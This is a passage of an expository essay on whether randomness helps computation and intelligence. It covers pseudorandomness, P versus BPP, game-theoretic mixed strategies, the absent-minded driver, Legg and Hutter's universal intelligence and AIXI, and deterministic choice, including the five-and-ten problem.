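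A test here is a program D that reads a string of bits and outputs 1 or 0. Given two sources of strings, X and Y, the advantage of D is

|Pr[D outputs 1 on a string from X] − Pr[D outputs 1 on a string from Y]|

If D outputs 1 on 60% of the strings from X and 50% of those from Y, its advantage is 0.1. The two sources are computationally indistinguishable if the advantage of every polynomial-time test shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as the length n grows. A generator is pseudorandom in this sense if its output from a random seed is indistinguishable from fair coin tosses.

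The small generator from the rain-and-snow example fails because its numbers (12, 15, 14, 9, ...) always alternate between even and odd. A test that outputs 1 when ten numbers in a row alternate will do so every time for this generator, but only one time in 512 for random numbers. Turing's trick with the digits of π also fails, because a test can calculate π and compare. Every fixed string fails, because some test has that string written into it. The definition applies only to a generator whose seed is hidden from the test.

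Blum and Micali built their generator from a calculation that is easy to do but apparently hard to reverse. With the prime number 19 and the starting number 5, for example, the generator raises 2 to the power 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 19, which is 13. It then uses 13 as the next power, and repeating this gives 3, 8, 9, 18 and so on. For each number, it outputs 1 if the number is at most 9 and 0 if it is larger. With a prime hundreds of digits long, each step is still quick, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the power from the remainder, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could efficiently predict the generator's bits noticeably better than by guessing could also solve that problem efficiently.

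Yao proved that being unpredictable bit by bit is equivalent to passing every efficient test. Suppose a test's probability of outputting 1 differs by 0.1 between the generator's 1,000-bit strings and strings of 1,000 coin tosses. Start with a string of coin tosses and replace them with the generator's bits one at a time, from the left. The replacements change the probability by 0.1 in total, so at least one must change it by 0.0001 or more. There the test distinguishes the generator's next bit from a coin toss, so it can help predict that bit slightly better than chance. A generator whose next bit nobody can efficiently predict therefore passes every efficient test, known or unknown.

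These results depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. If P, the class of problems an efficient program can solve, equalled NP, the class whose solutions an efficient program can check, then an efficient program could find a seed that produced any given output of a generator, and no generator of this kind would be safe. A proof that one is safe would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem. Some of the assumptions also hold only for observers without a quantum computer. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient quantum algorithm for discrete logarithms, so a large enough quantum computer could tell Blum and Micali's bits from coin tosses.

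### P versus BPP

If an efficient program can't distinguish pseudorandom bits from coin tosses, it should behave almost identically with either. This suggests that we can remove the coins completely by running a BPP program once for every possible seed and taking a majority vote. A program that uses 1,000 tosses has about 10^301 possible sequences of tosses, but if a 30-bit seed were enough, there would be only about a billion seeds, or 1,000³. If switching to the generator changes the chance of a right answer by at most 0.1, then at least 56% of the seeds lead to the right answer, and the vote is correct. A billion runs is a lot, but the total time stays polynomial as long as the seed's length grows only like the logarithm of the number of tosses.

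Cryptographers need generators that run quickly and still resist attackers with far more time. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson noticed that replacing a BPP program's coin tosses is less demanding, because we know in advance how long the program runs and can let the generator run for longer. Impagliazzo explains in *Hardness as Randomness* that a hard computational problem supplies a small set of strings that a limited adversary can't distinguish from random ones, an idea that goes back to Yao.

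Nisan and Wigderson's generator picks many overlapping groups of bits from the seed, applies a hard yes-or-no function to each group, and outputs the answers. If an efficient program could tell these answers from coin tosses, it could be turned into a shortcut for computing the function. The function had to be so hard that no shortcut would do much better than guessing on a typical input. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed how to build such a function from one that is hard only on some inputs.

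Their theorem measures a problem's hardness by the size of the circuits it needs. A circuit is a fixed diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates that handles inputs of a single length, n. E is the class of problems that a deterministic program can solve in at most 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c. Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved that if some problem in E needs circuits with at least 2^(δn) gates, for some constant δ above zero, then P = BPP. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) also gives a weaker version, in which deterministic programs can solve every BPP problem in subexponential time if some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits larger than any polynomial. Subexponential time is longer than polynomial time but much shorter than the time needed to try every sequence of tosses.

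So either every problem in E has surprisingly small circuits, or every problem that can be solved efficiently with coins can also be solved efficiently without them. Most computer scientists expect the second, though most specialists had earlier come to agree with Gill's conjecture that P and BPP were different. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* attributes the change to the results connecting hardness with randomness, but says that people believe P = BPP "through clenched teeth". Testing for prime numbers is an encouraging example. Efficient randomised tests appeared in the 1970s, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an efficient deterministic one by removing the coins from a test that compares two formulas.

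Nobody has proved that P = BPP. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, including many on famous problems in this field. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post written the next day, that a proof of P = BPP was not among them. The release also lacked a proof that NEXP, a class even larger than E, contains problems that need more than polynomial-size circuits. Impagliazzo and Wigderson's assumption would imply this, so the release didn't prove their assumption either.

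One of the manuscripts does claim the corresponding result for memory, known as L = RL = BPL. L is the class of problems that a deterministic program can solve with working memory that grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For a million-bit input, that allows a small multiple of 20 bits. RL and BPL are the corresponding classes for programs that toss coins, and they differ in the kinds of error they allow. If the proof is right, any problem that a coin-tossing program can solve with this little memory can also be solved without coins, using at most a constant factor more memory. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), software called Lean has checked a formal version of the statement, but that version leaves out some of the manuscript's construction and its numerical bounds. BPP programs can use far more memory, so the result doesn't settle whether P =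 BPP.

Later that month, OpenAI announced a result that bears on the assumption itself. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* called the circuit assumptions "very plausible", partly because people expected NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, to need exponentially large circuits. The best-known of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describes OpenAI's algorithm, which solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every constant c above zero once n is large enough. He hadn't verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the old conjecture that no such algorithm exists was wrong.

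This makes 3-SAT a worse candidate for the hard problem that the theorem needs. It doesn't refute the assumption, which requires only one hard problem in E, and Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman problem. It should still make people a little less confident in hardness assumptions that rest mainly on nobody having found a faster method, and two other popular hardness assumptions were also refuted that month.

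In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof that certain algebraic formulas are hard to compute. Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that no independent check by human mathematicians was public yet. This kind of result can help remove the coin tosses from tests that compare formulas, but it wouldn't by itself prove P = BPP.

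### Random to any efficient observer

Even if P and BPP differ, a deterministic process could still look random to everyone who lacks its seed. Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that randomness may only be relative to an observer's power, and that for practical purposes the relevant tests are the efficient ones. Fortnow, in *Machine Learning and Complexity*, gives the result that any efficient model that describes a cryptographic generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution must be essentially the uniform distribution. An observer with limited computing power therefore can't do better than to treat the output as coin tosses, even though the seed determines every bit.

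This also limits what a program could lose by using pseudorandom bits instead of coin tosses. Suppose a program passes some exam 90% of the time with coin tosses and 50% of the time with pseudorandom bits. Then we could test the bits by feeding them to the program, running the exam and outputting 1 if the program passes. This test has an advantage of 0.4, which is impossible against a secure generator if the program and the examiner are both efficient. So if secure generators exist, replacing coin tosses with pseudorandom bits can't noticeably reduce any of an efficient program's abilities that an efficient examiner could measure, whether the exam is in chess, conversation or a thousand subjects at once.

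The program still needs a random seed, typically a few hundred bits, that the examiner doesn't know. An examiner who knew the seed could work out every "random" choice in advance and set an exam that the program was bound to fail. The generators used in language-model samplers are usually designed for speed, not this level of security.

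## 1997 to 2016: when a random choice beats a fixed rule, and formal definitions of general intelligence

Most examiners choose their questions without looking at the program they are testing. In that case the program doesn't need a secret seed or any random numbers, because for every method of answering that uses chance, there is a deterministic method that scores at least as well on average.

### The averaging argument

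Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a game in *Universal Intelligence* in which a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. Always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 wins a quarter of the time, and always guessing 1 wins half the time. A player who picks among the three guesses with equal probability wins (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or one third, of the time. Any other random mixture also wins at a weighted average of these three rates, so none can beat the fixed rule of always guessing 1, even though the coins are random.

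The same reasoning works for longer games, as long as the agent remembers everything that has happened.

1. A randomised policy gives a probability to each action for every possible history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far.
2. Before the game starts, we go through all the possible histories, draw one action for each with those probabilities, and write the results in a table.
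3. Histories get longer at every step, so the same one never comes up twice in a game. It therefore makes no difference whether the agent draws its action when it reaches a history or looks up the one we drew earlier.
4. So following the randomised policy is equivalent to picking a table at random and then obeying it. If table d has probability w(d) and earns V(d) on average, the policy earns w(d₁)V(d₁) + w(d₂)V(d₂) + …
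5. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term. At least one table therefore earns as much as the randomised policy, and a table is a deterministic policy.

Two rounds of the coin game need only 81 tables, because there are three possible first guesses and, after each of the three outcomes, three possible second guesses. A game that never ends has infinitely many tables, which turns the sum into an integral but doesn't change the conclusion. Game theorists call the equivalence in step 4 Kuhn's theorem, after Harold Kuhn, who published it in 1953.

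The argument also applies to exploration, which is probably the most common reason for putting randomness into a learning program. One of Legg and Hutter's example agents keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward and takes a random action one time in ten, which lets it discover better ones. Some fixed schedule of experiments would do at least as well, although finding it might be hard.

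Step 3 of the argument assumes that the agent can tell different histories apart. Step 4 assumes that each table's average reward is a fixed number, which is true if the environment responds only to what the agent does. If the environment also responds to how the agent decides, or if the agent forgets, a random choice can beat every fixed rule.

### An opponent who knows the rule

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins a penny from Ben if the sides match and loses one to him if they differ. If Anna follows a fixed rule that Ben knows, he can always show the opposite side, and she loses every round. If she shows heads or tails with equal probability, her average winnings are zero whatever Ben does.

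Only showing heads with probability 1/2 guarantees that she loses nothing on average. If she shows heads with probability p, she averages 2p − 1 pennies a round when Ben shows heads and 1 − 2p when he shows tails. Ben picks whichever is worse for her. At p = 0.6, he shows tails and she loses an average of 0.2 pennies a round.

Game theorists call a random mixture of this kind a mixed strategy. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that mixed strategies give a value to every two-player game in which each player has finitely many options and one player's gain is the other's loss. The value is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent her from exceeding. In matching pennies the value is zero, but if Anna can use only fixed rules, she can't guarantee losing less than a penny every round.

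This is consistent with the averaging argument. Once Ben has settled on a way of playing, Anna has a fixed reply that does at least as well as mixing. If he shows heads 60% of the time regardless of what she does, she can always show heads and win an average of 0.2 pennies a round. But here Ben chooses after learning her rule, so the way he plays depends on which rule she picks.

Anna doesn't need physical randomness to keep Ben from predicting her. She can take her choices from a secure pseudorandom generator with a secret seed. Her choices are then deterministic given the seed, but if Ben has limited computing power, he can't do noticeably better than guessing. Physical randomness isn't enough by itself either, because if a quantum device generates her choices and Ben has a copy of its output, she loses every round. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, gave a similar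 example with two copies of a quantum random string, one of which goes to the opponent. Random play stops a cleverer opponent from exploiting the player, but it doesn't exploit the opponent. Yudkowsky also observed that someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random still wins only a third of the time.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an example with no opponent. A driver approaches two motorway exits. Leaving at the first earns him 0, leaving at the second earns him 4, and driving past both earns him 1. The exits look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

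He can't follow the rule "leave at the second exit", because he never knows which exit he is at. The only fixed rules available to him are to leave, which earns 0, and to continue, which earns 1. But suppose he continues with probability p each time he reaches an exit. On average he earns

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He leaves at the first exit on 1/3 of his trips and at the second on 2/9, and he misses both on 4/9.

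The averaging argument fails at step 3 because the same "history" occurs twice on one trip. If the driver tossed his coin once at home and obeyed it at both exits, he would earn at most 1. To earn more, he has to toss it again at each exit, so that he might act differently at two exits that look the same to him.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example revealed an inconsistency in our reasoning about such problems. Their argument, which *Paradox of the absentminded driver* quotes, starts with a driver who plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving would then earn him 2 on average, so he wants to change his plan even though he has learnt nothing new. But if his plan is to leave, he must be at the first exit, where leaving earns nothing.

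Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but that there is no inconsistency. We can check this for p = 2/3. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so when he finds himself at an exit, it is the first with probability 3/5. Leaving earns 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he will reach the second and earn 2 on average, and if he continues from the second, he will earn 1. Continuing earns 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. Since he can't gain by changing what he does at this exit, he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, classified the responses to their paper and addressed some of the points raised.

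The driver doesn't need indeterminism either. He could look at the seconds on his watch and leave if they read less than 20. This rule is deterministic if the watch counts as an input, and it also earns about 4/3 as long as the times at which he reaches the two exits are unrelated. A single bit of memory recording whether he had passed an exit would help him much more than a coin, because he could then earn 4 every time.

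A reader of *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* described a similar game for two copies of the same player, who can't communicate and win only if one picks A and the other picks B. Under any fixed rule, both copies make the same choice and lose, but if each tosses a coin, they win half the time. If the copies were numbered 1 and 2, the fixed rule "1 picks A, 2 picks B" would win every time. The coin helps the copies and the driver because they have no input that distinguishes their situations.

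### Yudkowsky and Aaronson on random algorithms

In November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, argued in two blog posts that cases like these are rare exceptions. His example in *Worse Than Random* (2008) was a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. Guessing at random works better than entering 0-0-0-0 over and over, but only because the latter repeats a combination that has already failed. Trying the combinations in order works better still, because it never repeats one. It takes about 80,000 tries on average, compared with 160,000 for random guessing.

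Yudkowsky concluded that if randomness improves an algorithm, some step must have been doing worse than random, and that a programmer who knows which step should be able to write a deterministic version that beats the randomized one. He made exceptions for algorithms that face an opponent and for problems where using all the available knowledge would take too much computing. In the second case programmers usually use a pseudorandom generator, which he pointed out is deterministic.

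The next day he took on a harder case, where a textbook proof seems to favour the random version. The weighted majority algorithm combines the yes-or-no predictions of n experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm predicts the answer with more total weight behind it, then halves the weight of each expert who was wrong.

Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so the total weight falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes, the total is at most n × (3/4)^M. The total is also at least (1/2)^m, the weight of an expert who has made m mistakes, so M is at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n). The randomised version picks each side with a probability equal to its share of the weight, and a similar proof limits its expected mistakes to 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the limit is about 34 mistakes for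 the deterministic version and 19 expected mistakes for the randomised one.

Yudkowsky explained that both limits are for the worst possible sequence of questions. For the deterministic version, that is a sequence in which slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong answer every time, as an opponent who knew the weights could arrange. The randomised version's better limit holds only if the opponent can't see the random numbers. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems. One reader simulated experts who made independent errors and reported that it did, without giving figures. This isn't surprising, because if 70% of the cards in a deck are blue and the rest are red, always betting on blue wins 70% of the time, whereas betting on blue 70% of the time and on red 30% of the time wins only 58%.

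The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments. Citing the averaging argument, he agreed that randomness never helps if we know the probability of each input and care about average performance. But he said randomness provably can help if we want an algorithm that works well on every input.

Aaronson's first example compared a deterministic algorithm that was always right with a randomised one that was only probably right. A reader objected that this was unfair, so he gave another. In a string of n bits, exactly a quarter are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half. For any deterministic algorithm, there is a string on which it finds only 0s until it has checked n/4 + 1 bits. An algorithm that checks bits at random has one chance in four of finding a 1 each time (Aaronson first said one in two, and a reader corrected him), so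 it needs about four checks on average. As soon as it finds a 1, the answer is certain. For a string of a million bits, the deterministic algorithm may need 250,001 checks, while the chance that the randomised one needs more than 100 is less than one in a trillion.

Some readers objected that a deterministic algorithm also needs only a few checks on average, which is true if the average is over randomly chosen strings. Aaronson meant the average over the algorithm's own coin tosses. That average is about four checks for any string, even one chosen by someone who has read the program.

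Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but wanted to replace the phrase "in the worst case" with a statement that the environment is a hostile superintelligence that can read everything in the program's mind except the random bits. Aaronson agreed that the theory makes this assumption. He said that computer scientists don't literally believe it, but they don't presume to know which inputs their programs will receive. Yudkowsky answered that once programmers know the probabilities, they should design for those instead of for the worst case. Aaronson called that an "enormous 'once'", because programmers usually have only a vague idea of what their inputs will look like.

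Aaronson's caution seems right in practice. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, splits a list into the items below and above a chosen item, then sorts each part in the same way. If it always chooses the first item, sorting a million items that are already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons. Choosing at random takes around 25 million. Lists that are already in order are common, so this problem can arise without an adversary. But a programmer can also solve it with a pseudorandom generator and a fixed seed, which keeps the program deterministic, unless somebody who knows the seed deliberately constructs a bad list. So even Aaronson's position requires only that the inputs be unrelated to the program's choices, which is a weaker condition than nondeterminism.

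### A formula for intelligence

Whether any of this matters for general intelligence depends on what general intelligence is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and summarised them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula, which they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

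- π is the agent. It gives a probability to each action, based on the complete history of observations, rewards and actions. Legg and Hutter explicitly don't require it to be deterministic. A deterministic agent is one that always gives a single action a probability of 1.
- μ is an environment, which gives a probability to each observation and reward based on the same history. It might be a game of chess, a maze or a series of coin tosses.
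- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Rewards are never negative.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns in that environment on average.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

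Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In simple environments, an agent that expects the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10 will do better than one that expects 58, which a more complicated formula would give.

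Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it earns almost no reward outside chess. An agent that chooses its actions at random also scores badly. Legg and Hutter rank it lowest of all agents that aren't trying to fail.

A toy version with only two environments shows why. One of them, which comes from their paper, pays the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. I've no need of chess here; the other environment, added for comparison, pays whenever the agent repeats its previous action. The rewards halve each time, so half of all the reward on offer depends on the first comparison. Suppose both environments have equal weight. The agents then earn these shares of the available reward:

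| Agent | Alternating pays | Repeating pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always alternates | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Alternates once, then does whatever pays | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The agent that always alternates is deterministic and does no better than the random one. The last agent is also deterministic, but it does better because it learns. No agent could beat its 75%, since every agent has to make the first choice without any evidence.

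A random or foolish agent can still do better by luck in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or No?" and hands over the note for every "Yes". Any sensible player soon says "Yes" each time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A player who fails to notice the pattern might survive. The formula deals with such cases by averaging over all environments, since in most of them an agent isn't punished for learning.

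### AIXI

The averaging argument applies to the whole formula. In each environment, a randomised agent's reward is a weighted average of the rewards of deterministic agents, with the same weights in every environment. Its universal intelligence is therefore the same weighted average of theirs, so at least one deterministic agent scores at least as high.

For any deterministic program, E contains an environment that runs a copy of the program and rewards only actions that differ from the copy's. The program gets no reward there, while an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions would get about half the available reward. But Legg and Hutter fix the environments and their weights before any agent is tested. Such an environment lowers the score of the agent it copies, and by the averaging argument, some other deterministic agent still does at least as well overall as the coin-tosser.

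The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier. It works as follows.

1. It starts by giving every environment μ in E the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to what just happened. An environment that had ruled this out drops to zero.
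3. For each possible action, it calculates the total future reward it can expect, averaged over the environments with their current weights and assuming that it will keep choosing in the best way.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward. If there is a tie, a fixed rule can settle it.

AIXI never needs a random number, so by this definition a deterministic agent can have the greatest possible general intelligence. In the toy world above, the agent that alternates once and then takes whichever action earns reward is a simple version of AIXI.

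No program can implement AIXI exactly. To find the shortest description of an environment, it would have to determine which of the shorter programs eventually stop, and no program can do that in every case. Adding coin tosses wouldn't help, as de Leeuw and colleagues proved in 1956. Even if AIXI could look up the length of each shortest description, considering every possible future would take far too long.

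The averaging argument also shows that real programs can score almost as well without tossing coins. Because rewards are never negative, nearly all of a coin-tossing program's score comes from a finite number of environments, steps and tosses. Some fixed string of tosses earns at least the program's average score over those steps. If we write that string into the program and have it repeat a single action afterwards, we get a deterministic program that scores almost as high as the original, and we can make the gap as small as we like by using a longer string. Like Adleman's argument about efficient programs, this proves that a suitable string exists but gives no method for finding it.

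Dobrev (2022), in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition*, grades deterministic policies by their expected performance across possible worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. The best policy is incomputable, but some computable policies come close to it, and he defines AI as a computable policy that is close enough. He also describes a program that satisfies this definition, though he admits that it is far too slow to use.

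### Agents that only replay a recording

Anyone who shares Ned Block's view that a lookup table isn't intelligent will object to all of these definitions, because they measure only what an agent achieves. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't matter whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. They likewise count consciousness and free will only if these affect measurable performance. So they would disagree with Block about the table, but they wouldn't judge its intelligence by whether it is deterministic.

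In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) studies agents that are deterministic by definition. An agent is a function that takes the rewards and observations so far and returns an action. An environment is a function that takes the actions so far and returns a reward and an observation. He thinks this framework still covers many, perhaps all, practical uses of a general-purpose AI, including translating documents and analysing how proteins fold.

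He proves that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. Suppose an agent learns to play a video game that always starts the same way and contains no chance events. We record every button it presses. A second agent that ignores the screen and presses the same buttons in the same order gets exactly the same score. For every agent in a deterministic environment, there is another that ignores its observations and does equally well.

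The recording fails if we switch to a different game. It would also fail if the game dealt its challenges at random, so randomness can be useful in a test even though the agent being tested doesn't need it. I think many people have this failure in mind when they call a deterministic program "just a fixed set of responses". That complaint applies to the double but not to the agent that watched the screen, which is also deterministic but responds to what happens.

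Alexander therefore compares agents across infinitely many environments by counting each environment as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it. With finitely many environments, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow would rule out any reasonable way of combining the votes except letting one environment decide everything, which would bring back the single-environment comparison. With infinitely many, there are other ways, based on ultrafilters, which specify which sets of environments are large enough to win. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down, so nobody could run this as a test.

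### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem with Legg and Hutter's formula is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which they call the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, since the new machine can run a translator for the old one. But as they admit, the switch can change which of two agents scores higher.

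Suppose we change the machine in the toy world so that the environment that rewards repeating has 90% of the weight. An agent that always repeats and never learns now earns 90% of the available reward. The learner that starts by alternating earns 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but said that nobody had found an elegant solution to the problem of choosing one. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice can make AIXI behave very badly, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Their result is a strong reason not to treat the formula as an objective ranking of agents, but it doesn't affect the point about determinism, because the averaging argument works for any choice of weights. A different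 machine changes which deterministic agent scores highest, but never gives an advantage to agents that use chance.

### Agents that predict one another

E contains only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so AIXI doesn't consider any environment that contains another AIXI. If two AIXI agents played matching pennies, each would be trying to learn about an opponent that appears in none of the environments it considers.

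To handle this case, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a given program, which can itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

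The oracle needs that last rule to handle a program like the one Turing used, which asks for a prediction of itself and then does the opposite. The program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". An oracle that always gives the same answer is wrong, because the program always outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the case where the rules allow a random answer, so the oracle is consistent. A fixed-point theorem, of the kind that John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, shows that an oracle can be consistent in this way about all such programs at once.

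If Anna and Ben both use a reflective oracle to predict each other at matching pennies, the only consistent outcome is that each shows heads half the time. Any other prediction would give one of them a reason to do something different. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extended this to learning agents in 2016. They described a set of environments large enough to include the agents themselves. They showed that agents learn to play close to an equilibrium, even in games they don't know beforehand, if they repeatedly pick an environment at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were the real one.

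So an oracle that must predict perfectly needs randomness, because no deterministic oracle could give correct answers about every program that consults it. But real programs have limited time, even when they can read each other's code, and one that tries to predict its own predictor may not finish. Between such programs, Anna's secret seed is still enough, provided that Ben can't discover it or calculate her next move in time.

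## 2004 to 2025: how a deterministic program can choose and pursue goals

Legg and Hutter's formula and the games between Anna and Ben require an agent that has goals and chooses between actions. Many people doubt that a deterministic program can do either. Its inputs fix what it will do, so it seems to have nothing to choose, and any goal it appears to have seems to belong to its programmer.

Engineers dealt with goals first. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purpose in terms of feedback. A homing torpedo has a purpose in their sense because it keeps measuring how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error. A bullet doesn't, because it goes where the gun pointed it even if the target moves. They pointed out that this kind of purpose is compatible with determinism,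 since the torpedo may follow deterministic laws throughout.

Dennett later approached the same question by asking how we predict things. We could predict a chess computer's moves from what he called the physical stance, by calculating the currents in its circuits, or from the design stance, by working through its program. It is usually much easier to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then working out which move would be sensible. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), by the philosopher Christian List, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". This definition doesn't require randomness. If anything, regular behaviour helps a system meet it, because the system has to be predictable.

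### "Could" in a chess engine

A chess engine is a program that picks chess moves. Suppose White's queen is attacking a pawn, which a black bishop defends. Players traditionally count a pawn as one point, a rook as five and a queen as nine. The engine tries out White's legal moves and Black's replies on a copy of the board in its memory. If the queen takes the pawn, the bishop takes the queen, and White ends up eight points down. If White castles, neither side gains anything. If White's knight attacks the king and a rook at the same time, White wins the rook and is five points up. The engine plays the knight move because it has the highest score.

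This simple engine uses no random numbers, so the knight move was its only possible output in this position. But it still had to evaluate the queen capture, because it finds the best move by comparing scores. If the bishop had been on another square, the same program might have taken the pawn.

We naturally say that the queen could have taken the pawn but couldn't have jumped over another piece, even though the engine was never going to make either move. The rules of chess exclude the jump, so the engine never evaluates it. It does evaluate the capture, and rejects it only because of its score. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes that our ordinary word "could" works in much the same way. A simple planning program lists the states it can reach with one action, then with two, and so on, until it finds the goal. Someone in San Jose who knows how to drive to San Francisco,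 and from there to Berkeley, can put Berkeley on her list without leaving home. She could go to Berkeley in the sense that she knows a series of actions that would get her there if she wanted to take them.

On this account, a walker on a clifftop could jump off, even if it is physically impossible that she will. Jumping is among the actions she can consider, but her brain will never select it. Yudkowsky thinks this sounds contradictory partly because "could" can also mean that something has at least a small probability. In that sense, people could have a heart attack at any time, even though they can't choose to have one. He also thinks that someone who decided at random would hardly be in control of her decisions.

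Gary Drescher had drawn a related distinction in *Good and Real* (2006) between situation-action machines, which have a stored response for each situation, and choice machines, which work out what their possible actions would lead to and choose by comparing the outcomes. Block's lookup table is a situation-action machine and the chess engine is a choice machine, although both can be deterministic.

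A sceptic can reply that this explains why a chooser treats several actions as open but doesn't show that they are open. Yudkowsky would largely agree, because he thinks possibility is a feature of our picture of the world and not of the world itself. But the account still answers the complaint that a deterministic program has nothing to do when it chooses, because the program has to compare the actions and the result depends on that comparison.

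### The five-and-ten problem

The chess engine's model can compute the position after any legal move without including the engine, because the engine isn't on the board. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* considers a harder case, in which a deterministic decision procedure is part of the deterministic world it acts in. The procedure will select exactly one action, so it isn't obvious what "would happen" if it selected another.

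*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly an agent can reason about its own choices. In its example, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. The agent and its world are short programs, and the agent has the code of both. The world pays the agent the value of the note it takes. The agent spends a fixed amount of time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

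If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. This happens because in ordinary mathematical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "If Paris is in Spain, then I am the Pope" counts as true. The argument goes as follows.

1. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Suppose that P has a proof.
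2. The agent will find a proof that favours the $5, so it will take the $5.
3. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of P true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own logic can prove this.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system of this kind can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.
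6. P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has proved a true sentence, "if I take the $10, I get nothing", but it is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent's mistake is to treat it as a prediction about what would happen if it did.

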